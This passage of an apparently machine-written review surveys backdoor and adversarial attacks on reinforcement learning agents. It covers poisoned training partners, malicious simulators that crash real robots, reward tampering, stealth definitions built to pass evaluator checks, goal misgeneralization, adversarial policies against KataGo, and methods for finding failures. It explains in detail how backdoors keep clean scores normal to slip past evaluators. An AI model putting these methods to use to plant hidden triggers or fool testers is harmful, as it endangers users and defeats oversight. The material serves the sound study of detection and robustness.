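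### A backdoor planted by a training partner

Even the inception attack needs someone inside the victim's training system. *Fox in the Henhouse* assumes only that the victim trains against an opponent supplied by the adversary. The opponent occasionally pauses for four steps as a trigger, and deliberately plays badly if the victim responds as the adversary wants. The victim learns this response to the pause from its ordinary rewards.

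The paper's summary gives a trigger success rate above 90 per cent and a fall in return of over 80 per cent, with the trigger injected at a rate of 3 per cent during training. These are the best results from the main experiment, which covers twelve combinations of three games, two learning algorithms and two kinds of network. Trigger success exceeded 90 per cent in one combination, Boxing with a memory network, and was between 31 and 54 per cent in five of the six combinations without a memory network. The fall in return exceeded 80 per cent in three combinations and was as small as 28 per cent in another.

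All those falls also depend on the opponent spending 30 per cent of its time steps on the trigger. In Boxing, the victim's return was 82.6 with no triggers, 75.1 when triggers took up 5 per cent of the steps, and 13.1 at 30 per cent. A single pause lowers the victim's return only a little, so the adversary has to keep pausing to win.

The clean scores depend on how heavily the opponent used the trigger in training. The paper gives a full set for Pong with a network that has no long-term memory:

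| Trigger rate in training | Trigger success | Return, no triggers | Return, triggers in 30% of steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (honest) | n/a | 18.9 | 19.4 |
| 1% | 33.4% | 18.8 | 11.9 |
| 3% | 34.4% | 15.3 | 9.4 |
| 5% | 55.4% | 12.2 | 10.5 |

The honest row is the control missing from the study by Wang and colleagues. An honest policy does slightly better against an opponent that keeps pausing, so the pauses can't be what causes the drops in the other rows.

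At a rate of 1 per cent, the backdoor barely lowers the victim's clean return, but triggering it cuts the return by more than a third. At 3 per cent, the clean return falls by 19 per cent. The paper's table comparing clean and attacked training uses the 1 per cent rate, while its strongest attack results use 3 per cent, so the two sets of results come from different policies. In Simple Push, a game with continuous movements, the 3 per cent rate lowered the clean return from -24.4 to -42.7, a drop that any buyer with an honest policy for comparison would see.

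Still, the reduced access weakens the attack surprisingly little in the best case. The paper reports a repeat of the Boxing experiment with the methods of Kiourti and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, which need far more control over training. The triggered returns were 6.7 and 14.3, compared with 13.1 for the training partner.

Further training against ordinary opponents only partly removes these backdoors. After 128,000 extra steps, trigger success in the game Surround fell from 83.2 to 69.5 per cent, and triggering still cut the victim's return from 9.4 to 3.1. Wang and colleagues got a similar result when they retrained their victims on 1,000 normal games. The four-legged robot's win rate under the trigger rose from 23.8 to 39.0 per cent, but the humanoid's fell from 9.9 to 5.0 per cent in the same contest.

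### Malicious simulators and real robots

Rathbun and colleagues tested their untrusted-simulator attack, which has no access to rewards, on four Atari games, three simulated robots and two tasks that they also built in a real room, with five training runs of each. The clean returns and attack success rates for the simulated robots and for the simulated versions of the two real tasks were:

| Task | Honest clean return | Backdoored clean return | Attack success |
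| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 1,736 | 1,628 | 92.4% |
| Hopper (one-legged hopping) | 2,085 | 2,322 | 94.1% |
| Reacher (arm reaching a point) | -5.4 | -5.1 | 98.5% |
| Intersection (wheeled robot) | 238 | 227 | 92.3% |
| Waiter (robot carrying a ball) | 441 | 393 | 93.2% |

The clean return fell by 11 per cent on the Waiter task and rose by 11 per cent on Hopper. In the Atari game Frogger, the backdoored policies averaged 480 and those without a backdoor averaged 380. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that the attack's interference with the agent's actions works a little like robustness training, in which engineers deliberately disturb a policy so that it learns to cope. With five runs of each and a standard deviation of nearly 90, the Frogger difference could be chance, but someone choosing by clean score would still pick the backdoored policy.

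In an appendix, Rathbun and colleagues repeated the three simulated robot tasks with a different learning algorithm, TD3, and found no loss of clean return. The Hopper comparison should be ignored, however, because the honest TD3 baseline is 2085.4 with a standard deviation of 287.0, and both figures match the original algorithm's baseline to the first decimal place, which looks like a copying mistake.

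The researchers then moved the policies onto physical robots. In the Intersection task, a TurtleBot2 has to cross the path of another robot without hitting it. When the trigger was present, the TurtleBot2 accelerated, hardly turned and crashed. In the Waiter task, a Fetch robot carries a ball to a table. When the trigger was present, it swerved left, crashed and dropped the ball. The evidence consists of videos, along with speed and turning records from two runs per task. This shows that a backdoor can still work after a policy is moved from simulation to a physical robot with a noisy depth camera. Estimating a failure rate on hardware would take many more runs, and the 92 and 93 per cent in the table come from simulation.

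### How small a fall in the clean score can anyone see?

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) study an adversary that can alter training only by changing the stored rewards and doesn't know which learning algorithm the victim uses. The trigger is an unusual posture, such as Hopper's head bending 3 to 4 degrees, which the adversary fakes by changing the angle in the policy's observation. Over repeated training runs, the clean return fell by 2.18 per cent in Hopper and 4.59 per cent in Walker2D. With the trigger, the return fell by up to 82.31 per cent in Hopper and 71.27 per cent in Walker2D.

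A fall of 2.18 per cent is far smaller than the ordinary differences between honest policies. In the simulator study, honest Hopper policies had a standard deviation of 287 around a mean of 2,085, which is about 14 per cent. If Zhang and colleagues' policies vary by a similar amount, an experimenter would need more than 600 honest and 600 backdoored training runs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference:

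n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (13.8 / 2.18)² ≈ 630 runs per group

A buyer has only one policy, so more test episodes would measure that policy's mean score more precisely but can't show what it would have scored if its maker had trained it honestly.

In a test that mixes clean and triggered episodes, the backdoor's side effect on clean performance can also lower the mean score more than the trigger does. If both Hopper percentages are relative to the same normal policy, the largest triggered fall means that a triggered episode scores about 80 percentage points lower than an untriggered one. The trigger would then have to appear in roughly one episode in 37 to lower the test mean by another 2.18 per cent. Zhang and colleagues chose triggers that a normally trained policy rarely meets.

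Averages over training runs can also mislead in the other direction, by making an attack look easier to detect than it is. When Rathbun and colleagues applied a version of SleeperNets to the Intersection task, the clean return averaged 159, compared with 238 for honest policies, and they concluded that the attack would be easy to detect. But the standard deviation over the five runs was 138, so some of the policies probably drove almost normally while others were useless, and an adversary would discard the useless ones.

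### When the return doesn't fall under the trigger

In the experiments so far that measured a triggered return, it fell, so an evaluator who somehow obtained the trigger could confirm the backdoor by its effect on reward. PNAct (2025) is designed to defeat even that test. It attacks safe reinforcement learning, where the expected safety cost has to stay below a limit d. Its definition of stealth requires the return not to fall even when the trigger is present, while the safety cost goes over the limit. In the notation used earlier:

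J_triggered ≥ J_clean and J_c,triggered > d

The first condition makes the return gap zero or negative, so even a test of only triggered episodes would give a normal or higher mean return. Dilution is therefore no longer the difficulty. CVaR over returns need not fall either.

In a made-up example, a robot has a cost limit of 25. Without the trigger, its mean return is 20 and its mean cost is 22. With the trigger, its mean return is 21 and its mean cost is 60. This policy meets the definition, and someone looking only at return would think the trigger helped. If the triggered return were 17 instead, the policy would fail the definition, even though it would be just as unsafe.

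Checking results against the definition requires more than comparing two averages. Suppose the evaluator runs 100 clean and 100 triggered episodes, the returns have a standard deviation of 5 in each group, and the mean return is 20 in the clean episodes and 19 in the triggered ones. The standard error of the difference is about 0.7, so the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 2.4 to a gain of 0.4. The fall isn't statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a loss of 12 per cent, so they don't show that the policy maintained its return. To support a claim of stealth in this sense, the interval must exclude any loss larger than the researchers would call negligible.

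Whether an adversary can meet the definition depends on the task. It should be feasible where the safety limit holds the return down, as Liu and colleagues showed with a reward-maximising attack that used no planted backdoor. It should be much harder in motorway merging, where a crash ends the episode and forfeits the remaining reward. Safe reinforcement learning already defines a safety cost separate from the reward, so an evaluator who recorded that cost in triggered episodes would catch the attack.

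Attack researchers often don't report the safety cost of a triggered policy. The robot car in the *SleeperNets* and inception papers comes from a collection of safety-aware navigation tasks, and the target action is to accelerate. Rathbun and colleagues report how often the triggered car accelerated and how well the untriggered car performed, but neither paper gives the triggered car's safety cost.

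### The results side by side

The table takes one result from each study. The scores use different scales, so only comparisons within a row make sense.

| Study and task | What the adversary controls in training | Clean score, backdoored vs honest | Result with the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kiourti and colleagues, Breakout | Observations and rewards | Survives 621 vs 613 states | Survives 26 states (honest: 723) |
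| Wang and colleagues, Run to Goal, four-legged | Everything | Wins 49.9% vs 51.0% | Wins 23.8% |
| Rathbun and colleagues, *SleeperNets*, motorway merging | Recorded observations and rewards | 99.0% of honest return | Takes target action 100% of the time |
| Rathbun and colleagues, inception, Q\*bert | Recorded observations, actions and rewards, with rewards in the natural range | 18,381 vs 17,322 | Takes target action 100% of the time |
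| *Fox in the Henhouse*, Pong, 1% trigger rate | An opponent's moves | 18.8 vs 18.9 | Return 11.9 (honest: 19.4) |
| Rathbun and colleagues, simulators, Waiter | Observations and the effects of actions | 393 vs 441 | Takes target action 93.2% of the time |
| Zhang and colleagues, Hopper | Stored rewards | 2.18% lower | Return up to 82.31% lower |

The three Northeastern rows have no triggered return. *SleeperNets* recorded an ordinary episode, added the trigger to each observation afterwards and calculated how likely the policy was to take the target action. This measures the policy's response to the trigger in situations it reaches without the trigger. It doesn't show what happens after the policy has taken the target action for several steps and reached an unfamiliar situation, and it can't be converted into a return gap.

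Several of the triggers are also artificial. For the bitcoin, network defence and simulated MuJoCo robot tasks, and for the robot car in the inception paper, the Northeastern researchers added an extra number to the policy's observation that is 1 when the trigger is on and 0 otherwise. This was a reasonable way to keep trigger design from affecting their comparison of attack methods. But a real robot has no such input, and a policy can learn to respond to a dedicated switch more easily than to a pattern it must pick out of a camera image. The high success rates on these tasks therefore probably overstate how well an adversary would do in the field. The Intersection and Waiter results, with triggers seen through a depth camera, are better evidence of that.

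The clean scores are similar partly because of tuning. In the inception study, the researchers chose the share of altered training data to balance attack success against clean return, and most research groups chose both the task and the target action. A real adversary would tune an attack too, so the experiments do show that near-normal clean scores are achievable. They don't show what share of real backdoors would achieve them, because nobody has a sample of backdoors planted outside research.

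An evaluator also has much less information than these researchers had. Someone who receives a policy without knowing the trigger can measure only that policy's clean score, and often has no policy without a backdoor to compare it with.

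## Policies that can be steered without a planted backdoor

An honestly trained policy can also be open to outside control. Training adjusts a policy according to the reward it earns in the training situations, and many different rules of behaviour can earn the same reward there. An evaluator can tell which rule the policy has learned only in situations where the rules lead to different actions. An adversary who can create such a situation may be able to steer the policy without interfering with its training.

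### CoinRun

In CoinRun, a platform video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, its only reward. A program generates new levels, so memorising a route doesn't help. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

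The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward during training, so training did not favour one over the other. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a policy keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but appears to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the policy stops behaving sensibly.

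In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. A simple script that kept moving or jumping to the right, wherever the coin was, got it in 55.50 per cent of levels by bumping into it. With so many levels, the gap of 3.63 points can't be chance, but it doesn't show that the agent had learned to seek the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one recorded level, it keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

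Without the script for comparison, an agent with a success rate of 59 per cent would look like it was trying to get the coin and often failing.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agent miss it far less often, and more variation helped further. Such a small amount of variation is not enough in every environment. In a maze game, they trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until that area was quite large.

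One reason is that dilution affects training as well as testing. Suppose the coin is somewhere unusual in a fraction α of training levels, and running past it loses L points each time. The "go right" policy then loses only αL points on average, and training that stops slightly short of the best possible average may never correct it. Training can instead minimise the worst regret, which is the largest gap on any level between the best achievable return and the policy's return. A level's rarity then makes no difference. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can survive training that approximately maximises average return, but not training that approximately minimises the worst regret. In its grid-world experiments, regret-based methods did better than randomising the levels, although they didn't always find the policy predicted by the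 theory.

### Wrong goal or lost competence

A low return doesn't show whether a policy is incompetent in its new surroundings or is competently doing something else. Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares two explanations of a recorded run τ. Either an agent was trying to reach some goal R, or a "device" was following some fixed rule d with no goal at all:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

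p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

η is the prior weight of each goal or rule. If the return is low and p_agent is the larger of the two, the policy is pursuing the wrong goal. The test used a small grid world where every accessible square was a possible goal. Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation.

| Behaviour after the change | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of "agent" |
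| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

In the first row, the difference of 15.9 means the run is about 8 million times as likely under the "agent" explanation. However, the test requires a list of candidate goals, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

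An easier method is to change the suspected cue and see whether the behaviour changes with it. The CoinRun agent could have been heading for the end wall rather than just going right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it carried on through. Yet the critic, a part of the training program that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference to its estimates. An evaluator relying on those estimates would have wrongly concluded that the agent was heading for the wall.

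The two kinds of failure can overlap. Some agents plan by setting intermediate targets. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that judging whether such a target can be reached is itself a skill, so an agent that judges badly will choose bad targets and pursue them badly.

### From a wrong goal to control

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line was in the way). Anyone who can put a yellow gem in this maze can therefore usually choose where the agent goes. If the adversary's objective is to bring the agent to a particular square, controllability is about 89 per cent minus the chance that the agent would have gone there anyway.

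The researchers placed their objects at random and were not attempting an attack, so this last step is an inference. It also depends on the cue, because "go right" is less useful to an adversary, who would need to control the level's layout.

An adversary also needs the policy's preferences to be consistent, and there is now good evidence that they can be. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, some in one stage and others in two stages with different objects. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, for 100 episodes per pair. Nothing in training had required the agents to choose between these objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent, so that

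P(agent picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

A score difference of 2, for example, means the agent picks A about 88 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. Someone who had watched an agent make some of these choices could therefore predict most of the others and know which object to put down to attract it.

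It is harder to predict which feature will matter. Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced choices more than colour did, while the agent that chose the yellow gem relied on colour. They also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that played no part in the second task. A buyer who retrains a purchased policy for a new job may therefore inherit preferences from its old one.

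### Opponents that win without playing well

An adversary can also search for weaknesses directly. Gleave and colleagues attacked victims that had trained for at least 680 million time steps against earlier versions of their opponents. The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of that. In the game You Shall Not Pass, a simulated humanoid has to run past a blocker to a finish line. The adversarial blocker won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker. It fell to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

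The adversary's particular posture contributed to the runner's losses. Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unusual opponent would beat the runner, using one that moved at random and another that lay limp, and each won less than 1 per cent of games. In Kick and Defend, a penalty shootout, the same two opponents won 30 to 50 per cent of games in some match-ups, so some losses in that game come from incompetence under distribution shift. An evaluator who didn't run these two controls would attribute those losses to the adversary.

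The researchers also blinded the runner by replacing the opponent's position in its observation with a fixed value. The blinded runner did worse against a normal blocker, losing 78 per cent of games, but it beat the adversary 99 per cent of the time, so the adversary's earlier wins had depended on the runner seeing its position.

Retraining the runner against this adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87 per cent to about 10 per cent. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first originally had. It used a different method, lying on the ground where the runner would trip over it.

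### KataGo

The simulated humanoids were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Their adversary could run KataGo's network on any position, and its training used about 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well above the level of the best human players.

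In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group and then captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 99 per cent, and it often collapses only one move before the capture. Monitoring the policy's confidence would therefore give a warning too late.

KataGo searches possible continuations to choose its moves, and the amount of search is measured in visits. More search reduced the weakness only somewhat. With 10 million visits per move, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without a computer's help. Go players had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as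 Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using ring positions as the starting point for 0.08 per cent of its training games. The old adversary's win rate fell to zero over 50 games against a later version. After further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of 400 games against that version, even with KataGo's search set to 4,096 visits.

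*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and retraining KataGo. The other replaced the usual convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won. The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI.

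| Defence | New attack | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | New ring attack | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| Same version | "Gift" attack, using a rule against repeating positions | 91% at 512 visits |
| More positions added, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Adversary from the last round | 42% at 65,536 visits |
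| Same version | Adversary trained separately | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Old adversary, trained further | 78% at 65,536 visits |

None of the defences held, even though Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 version is already superhuman at 64 visits per move. The version retrained for nine rounds could beat all eight earlier adversaries with a modest amount of search, but it still lost to the ninth. The separately trained adversary needed less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the version it beat. The defences did make attacks harder, and blocking any one known attack took little computing power. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

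KataGo's losses are a different kind of failure from CoinRun's. KataGo still plays to win but lacks the competence to judge one type of position, and an adversary can use that only to beat it. The maze agent that prefers yellow gems navigates competently, so an adversary can choose its destination by placing a gem there. An evaluator who looks only for defeats and crashes would find KataGo's weakness but could miss the maze agent's, especially if the detour reduced its reward only slightly.

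### Damage that appears during further training

Some policies are first trained on recorded data, which is called offline training, and then continue learning from their own experience. Yu, Kang and Zhang, in *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning*, describe an attack on such policies that uses no trigger. The adversary tampers with the recorded rewards so that the policy's return is normal after offline training but falls once the owner trains it further.

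The attack manipulates the learner's estimates of how much reward each action will bring. A careful offline learner keeps these estimates low for actions missing from the data. The altered rewards raise the estimates for all actions at once without changing their order, so the policy behaves as before and passes its test. When further training begins, real experience corrects the estimates for familiar actions first. The untried actions now look better by comparison, so the agent tries them and its return falls.

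In Frozen Lake, a small grid game, the average return over five runs fell from 0.65 to 0.3 during further training. In the simulated robot tasks, the adversary altered 2 per cent of the recorded steps. The return in Walker2d fell from about 3,800 to 2,500, while untampered policies stayed between 3,200 and 4,000. In Hopper, it fell from about 3,000 to 2,600. The policies eventually recover because the new data is clean.

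More typical attacks on recorded data, such as the one in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), try to produce a policy with a low return, which an ordinary test would reveal. Yu and colleagues' attack lets the adversary control roughly when the policy gets worse, but little else about what it does. It would be hard to recognise, though, because performance often drops at the start of further training even without an attack. An adversary can also tamper with the newly collected data. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack that adds false records to this data to corrupt the model that an agent uses to predict the effects of its actions. A test result for a frozen policy therefore stops applying once the owner resumes training.

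### Shortcuts that nobody planted

In most of the rounds that the TrojAI evaluators analysed, at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged 4 to 14 per cent of the clean models. The evaluators wondered whether the flagged models contained natural trojans, the unplanted shortcuts mentioned earlier. Some of the evaluators prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities", since "trojan" implies that someone meant harm.

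Reese and colleagues give the example of a program that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. Schools often have a football pitch and military bases rarely do, so the program may learn to treat a pitch as a sign of a school. A military that knew this could build a pitch on its base to make the program more likely to label it a school.

To see how strong such weaknesses are, the evaluators took clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers and searched for small patches that would make each one misread signs. In the backdoored models, the most effective patches had often rediscovered the planted trigger. With those set aside, clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable. The evaluators conclude that no remaining patch of the same size and position as the planted triggers worked more than 80 per cent of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost always. (The sentence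 that gives this figure seems to be missing a "not", but the surrounding results support this reading.)

They also tried a more systematic way of finding shortcuts. For one class of image, they compared the error rate p among n images with some attribute to the error rate p′ among n′ images without it:

S = (p − p′) / √( p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′) )

where p\* is the error rate of the two groups together. A value of S far from zero means that the attribute goes with more or fewer errors than chance would explain. On satellite photographs of military facilities, S was −14.3 for the hour from 8:00 to 9:00. The evaluators tried many time windows and reported the most extreme, which exaggerates S, though probably not by enough to explain a value this large. A large S can also come from a small difference in a big sample. And an attacker must be able to change the attribute: a base can build a football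 pitch, but it can't easily choose when a satellite passes over.

This work covered image classifiers and, separately, language models, but not reinforcement learning policies. However, CoinRun's "go right" rule is the same kind of shortcut, one that happened to earn reward during training.

### Can an evaluator tell planted from natural?

The strength of the effect is an unreliable clue to whether a backdoor was planted. The traffic-sign results suggest that planted triggers work more dependably than natural ones. Yet the Go adversary won all 1,000 of its games against KataGo with search turned off, although KataGo had no planted backdoor. Planted backdoors can also be weaker. In the *BACKDOORL* contests, the backdoored robots still won 10 to 24 per cent of games after their opponent triggered them by standing still. Gleave and colleagues' untampered runner would look much the same to a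 spectator, winning about 14 per cent of games against an opponent lying on the ground.

Trying the same attack on policies from other suppliers gives somewhat better evidence. A natural weakness often comes from the training method, so other policies may share it, whereas a backdoor planted in one supplier's policy shouldn't work on anyone else's. Without further training, the Go adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. An attack that fails to transfer proves little, because even policies trained in the same way can differ in how vulnerable they are. In a sumo game, Gleave and colleagues' adversary won 88 per cent of games against one victim but only 62 and 45 per cent against two other such policies.

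In some cases, no test of a policy can show, even in principle, whether its flaw was deliberate. Langosco and colleagues left the coin in the same place throughout CoinRun training, and the agent learned to run right. A saboteur who wanted that behaviour could do the same and get an identical policy. Training records or emails might reveal whether the behaviour was intended.

An evaluator can decide whether a policy is safe to use without knowing where a weakness came from. The origin does matter for choosing a remedy and for scoring a detector. TrojAI, for example, counted every flagged clean model as a false alarm, even though the warning might have been useful to the owner of a clean model with an exploitable shortcut.

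## Testing a policy by searching for failures and training attackers

An evaluator who has no trigger to try and doesn't know where a policy is weak can pick out ordinary episodes that are likely to go wrong, or train an attacker against the policy. Either approach can work better than running ordinary episodes and waiting for a failure.

### Searching for failures with help from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues proposed the first method in 2018. It treats each episode as a starting condition x, which the evaluator chooses, plus some randomness that nobody controls. For their simulated humanoids, x was the pose the robot started in. For a simulated racing car, it was the shape of the track. Each episode either ended in a catastrophic failure (a fall, or a collision with a wall) or it didn't, so the useful thing to know is

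f(x) = the probability that the agent fails when it starts from x

If the evaluator knew f exactly, the quickest way to find a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly from the starting condition with the highest f. Estimating f by running the agent from many starting conditions and training a classifier on the results is hard, because the classifier needs many failures to learn from. The median humanoid agent had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, and running the finished agent for that many episodes again would produce only two or three falls.

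Earlier versions of the same agent fell much more often, so Uesato and colleagues trained a network, the failure predictor, on records kept during training. Each record gave the start, how far training had progressed, how much random exploration the agent was using, and whether it failed. The network could learn from the early versions which starts were hard. Its estimates of the finished agent's failure probability may be far too high or too low, but finding failures only requires ranking the starts correctly. If the failure probability is the difficulty of the start multiplied by the clumsiness of the agent, the clumsiness is the same for every start and doesn't affect the ranking.

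The evaluator draws a batch of starting conditions from the ordinary distribution, runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. Each round uses a new batch because the predictor could be wrong about any one starting condition.

For the median humanoid agent, guided search took an average of 33 episodes to find a fall, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For the median driving agent, the figures were 5 and 1,000. Finding a humanoid's fall would have taken about 77 hours of computing with random testing, but took 6 minutes with guided search, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, took about 10,000 episodes for the median humanoid. It found no falls for one of the five humanoids, because that agent had learned to cope with those conditions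 but could still fall from others.

### From one failure to a failure rate

Finding a fall in 33 episodes doesn't mean that the agent falls once in 33 episodes, since the evaluator chose hard starts on purpose. Importance weights correct for this. Let p(x) be the probability of a start in ordinary use and q(x) its probability in the test. Let Cᵢ be 1 if episode i ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. Then

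estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ wᵢCᵢ, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Suppose 1 per cent of starts are hard, the agent fails from 1 per cent of those, and it never fails from the rest. Its true failure rate is 0.0001, so 10,000 ordinary episodes would produce about one failure. If the evaluator instead draws hard starts half the time, 10,000 episodes include about 5,000 hard starts and 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02/10,000 = 0.0001. This matches the true rate, and it varies much less by chance than an estimate from the same number of ordinary episodes.

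The estimate is unbiased as long as the test has some chance of drawing every start from which the agent could fail. Uesato and colleagues show that it is least noisy when q(x) is proportional to p(x) · √f(x). A poor predictor adds noise without adding bias, but the noise can be dangerous. In the example, an easy start has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, and one unexpected failure from such a start would triple the estimate. If the agent can fail from easy starts but happens not to during the test, the estimate is too low and the evaluator cannot tell from the data. Training the predictor on weaker agents helps a little because it tends to make the predictor overestimate risk. For the humanoid, the researchers also used a predictor that assigns higher risk to starts unlike any in its records.

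The guided method needed 15,000 humanoid episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95 per cent of the time, and ordinary testing needed 510,000. Both figures are far higher than the 33 episodes for the search, because a search can stop at the first failure, while a good estimate has to cover every kind.

The same estimates help testers choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent saved at different points in training. By the end of ordinary testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the tester would have had to choose among them at random. The guided method soon found failures in the weaker versions and selected a version that was more than three times as reliable.

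### Why guided search can miss a backdoor

Guided search tests only starts that ordinary use could produce, because the test distribution q(x) is zero wherever p(x) is zero. For example, it would never test a LavaWorld observation with a constant added. The search also varies only how an episode starts, so it can't find triggers that appear later, such as an opponent who pauses halfway through a game.

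Guided search can reach a naturally occurring trigger, like the plus sign of lava, but only if the predictor rates it as risky. The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. An unfinished LavaWorld agent dies for many reasons, and the predictor may well learn that narrow approaches to the gap are dangerous and that plus signs are harmless. If it rates layouts with a plus sign as one hundredth as risky as the others, the rule q ∝ p · √f makes the test draw them about a tenth as often as ordinary testing would. A 95 per cent chance of meeting the trigger then requires about 300,000 episodes instead of 30,000.

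If a backdoor develops gradually during training, the training records might show early agents dying more often at plus signs than elsewhere. But a buyer with only the finished weights doesn't have those records, and a dishonest supplier could edit them.

### Training an attacker against a frozen policy

The second method can also test the policy outside ordinary situations. The evaluator freezes the policy and uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker that earns reward when the policy loses reward. This kind of training, with the attacker as an opponent, produced the adversaries that beat the simulated humanoids and KataGo. The attacker can also alter the policy's observations, usually changing each number by at most a fixed limit ε.

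Freezing the policy makes the attacker's task much easier. A frozen policy always responds to an input with the same action probabilities, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. Attacking it is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem that standard software can handle. Many methods for making policies robust instead train the policy and its attacker in turns, so each learns against something that keeps changing. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *UACER* how this destabilises training.

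A simpler attack looks for the alteration that most changes the policy's next action. It ignores later consequences, which matter a great deal in some tasks. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The narrow bridge is better in clear weather but worse in fog. An attacker that plans ahead could leave the agent alone until it is on the narrow bridge, where a small steering error is fatal. According to the paper, an early group of defences trained policies to respond smoothly to small changes in their input. These defences failed against stronger attacks, partly because their designers had no practical way to build an attacker that took long-term reward into account.

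Three learned attackers are now standard in tests of simulated robots. The first, SA-RL, receives the true state at each step and outputs an altered observation within the limit. The policy acts on the altered observation, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the policy's. Over many episodes, the attacker learns which alterations most reduce the policy's long-run reward. Training it requires no knowledge of the policy's network. But it has to choose a change for every number in the observation, so it learns slowly when observations are large, such as camera images.

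PA-AD divides the work in two. A trained component, the "director", chooses a harmful action â for the policy to take, which for a robot is only a few motor commands. A separate calculation then finds the altered observation that brings the policy closest to that action:

õ = the observation within ε of o that minimises ‖π(õ) − â‖²

This calculation uses the network's gradients, which describe how its output responds to small changes in each input, so PA-AD needs white-box access.

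Robust SARSA trains a network Q(s, a), rather than an attacking policy, to estimate how much reward the frozen policy will collect after taking action a in state s. It then alters each observation so that the policy chooses an action with a low estimate. An extra training term keeps the estimates from varying wildly between similar actions, which could mislead the attack. The method also needs the policy's gradients, but it usually takes less training than the other two.

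### What a weak attack hides

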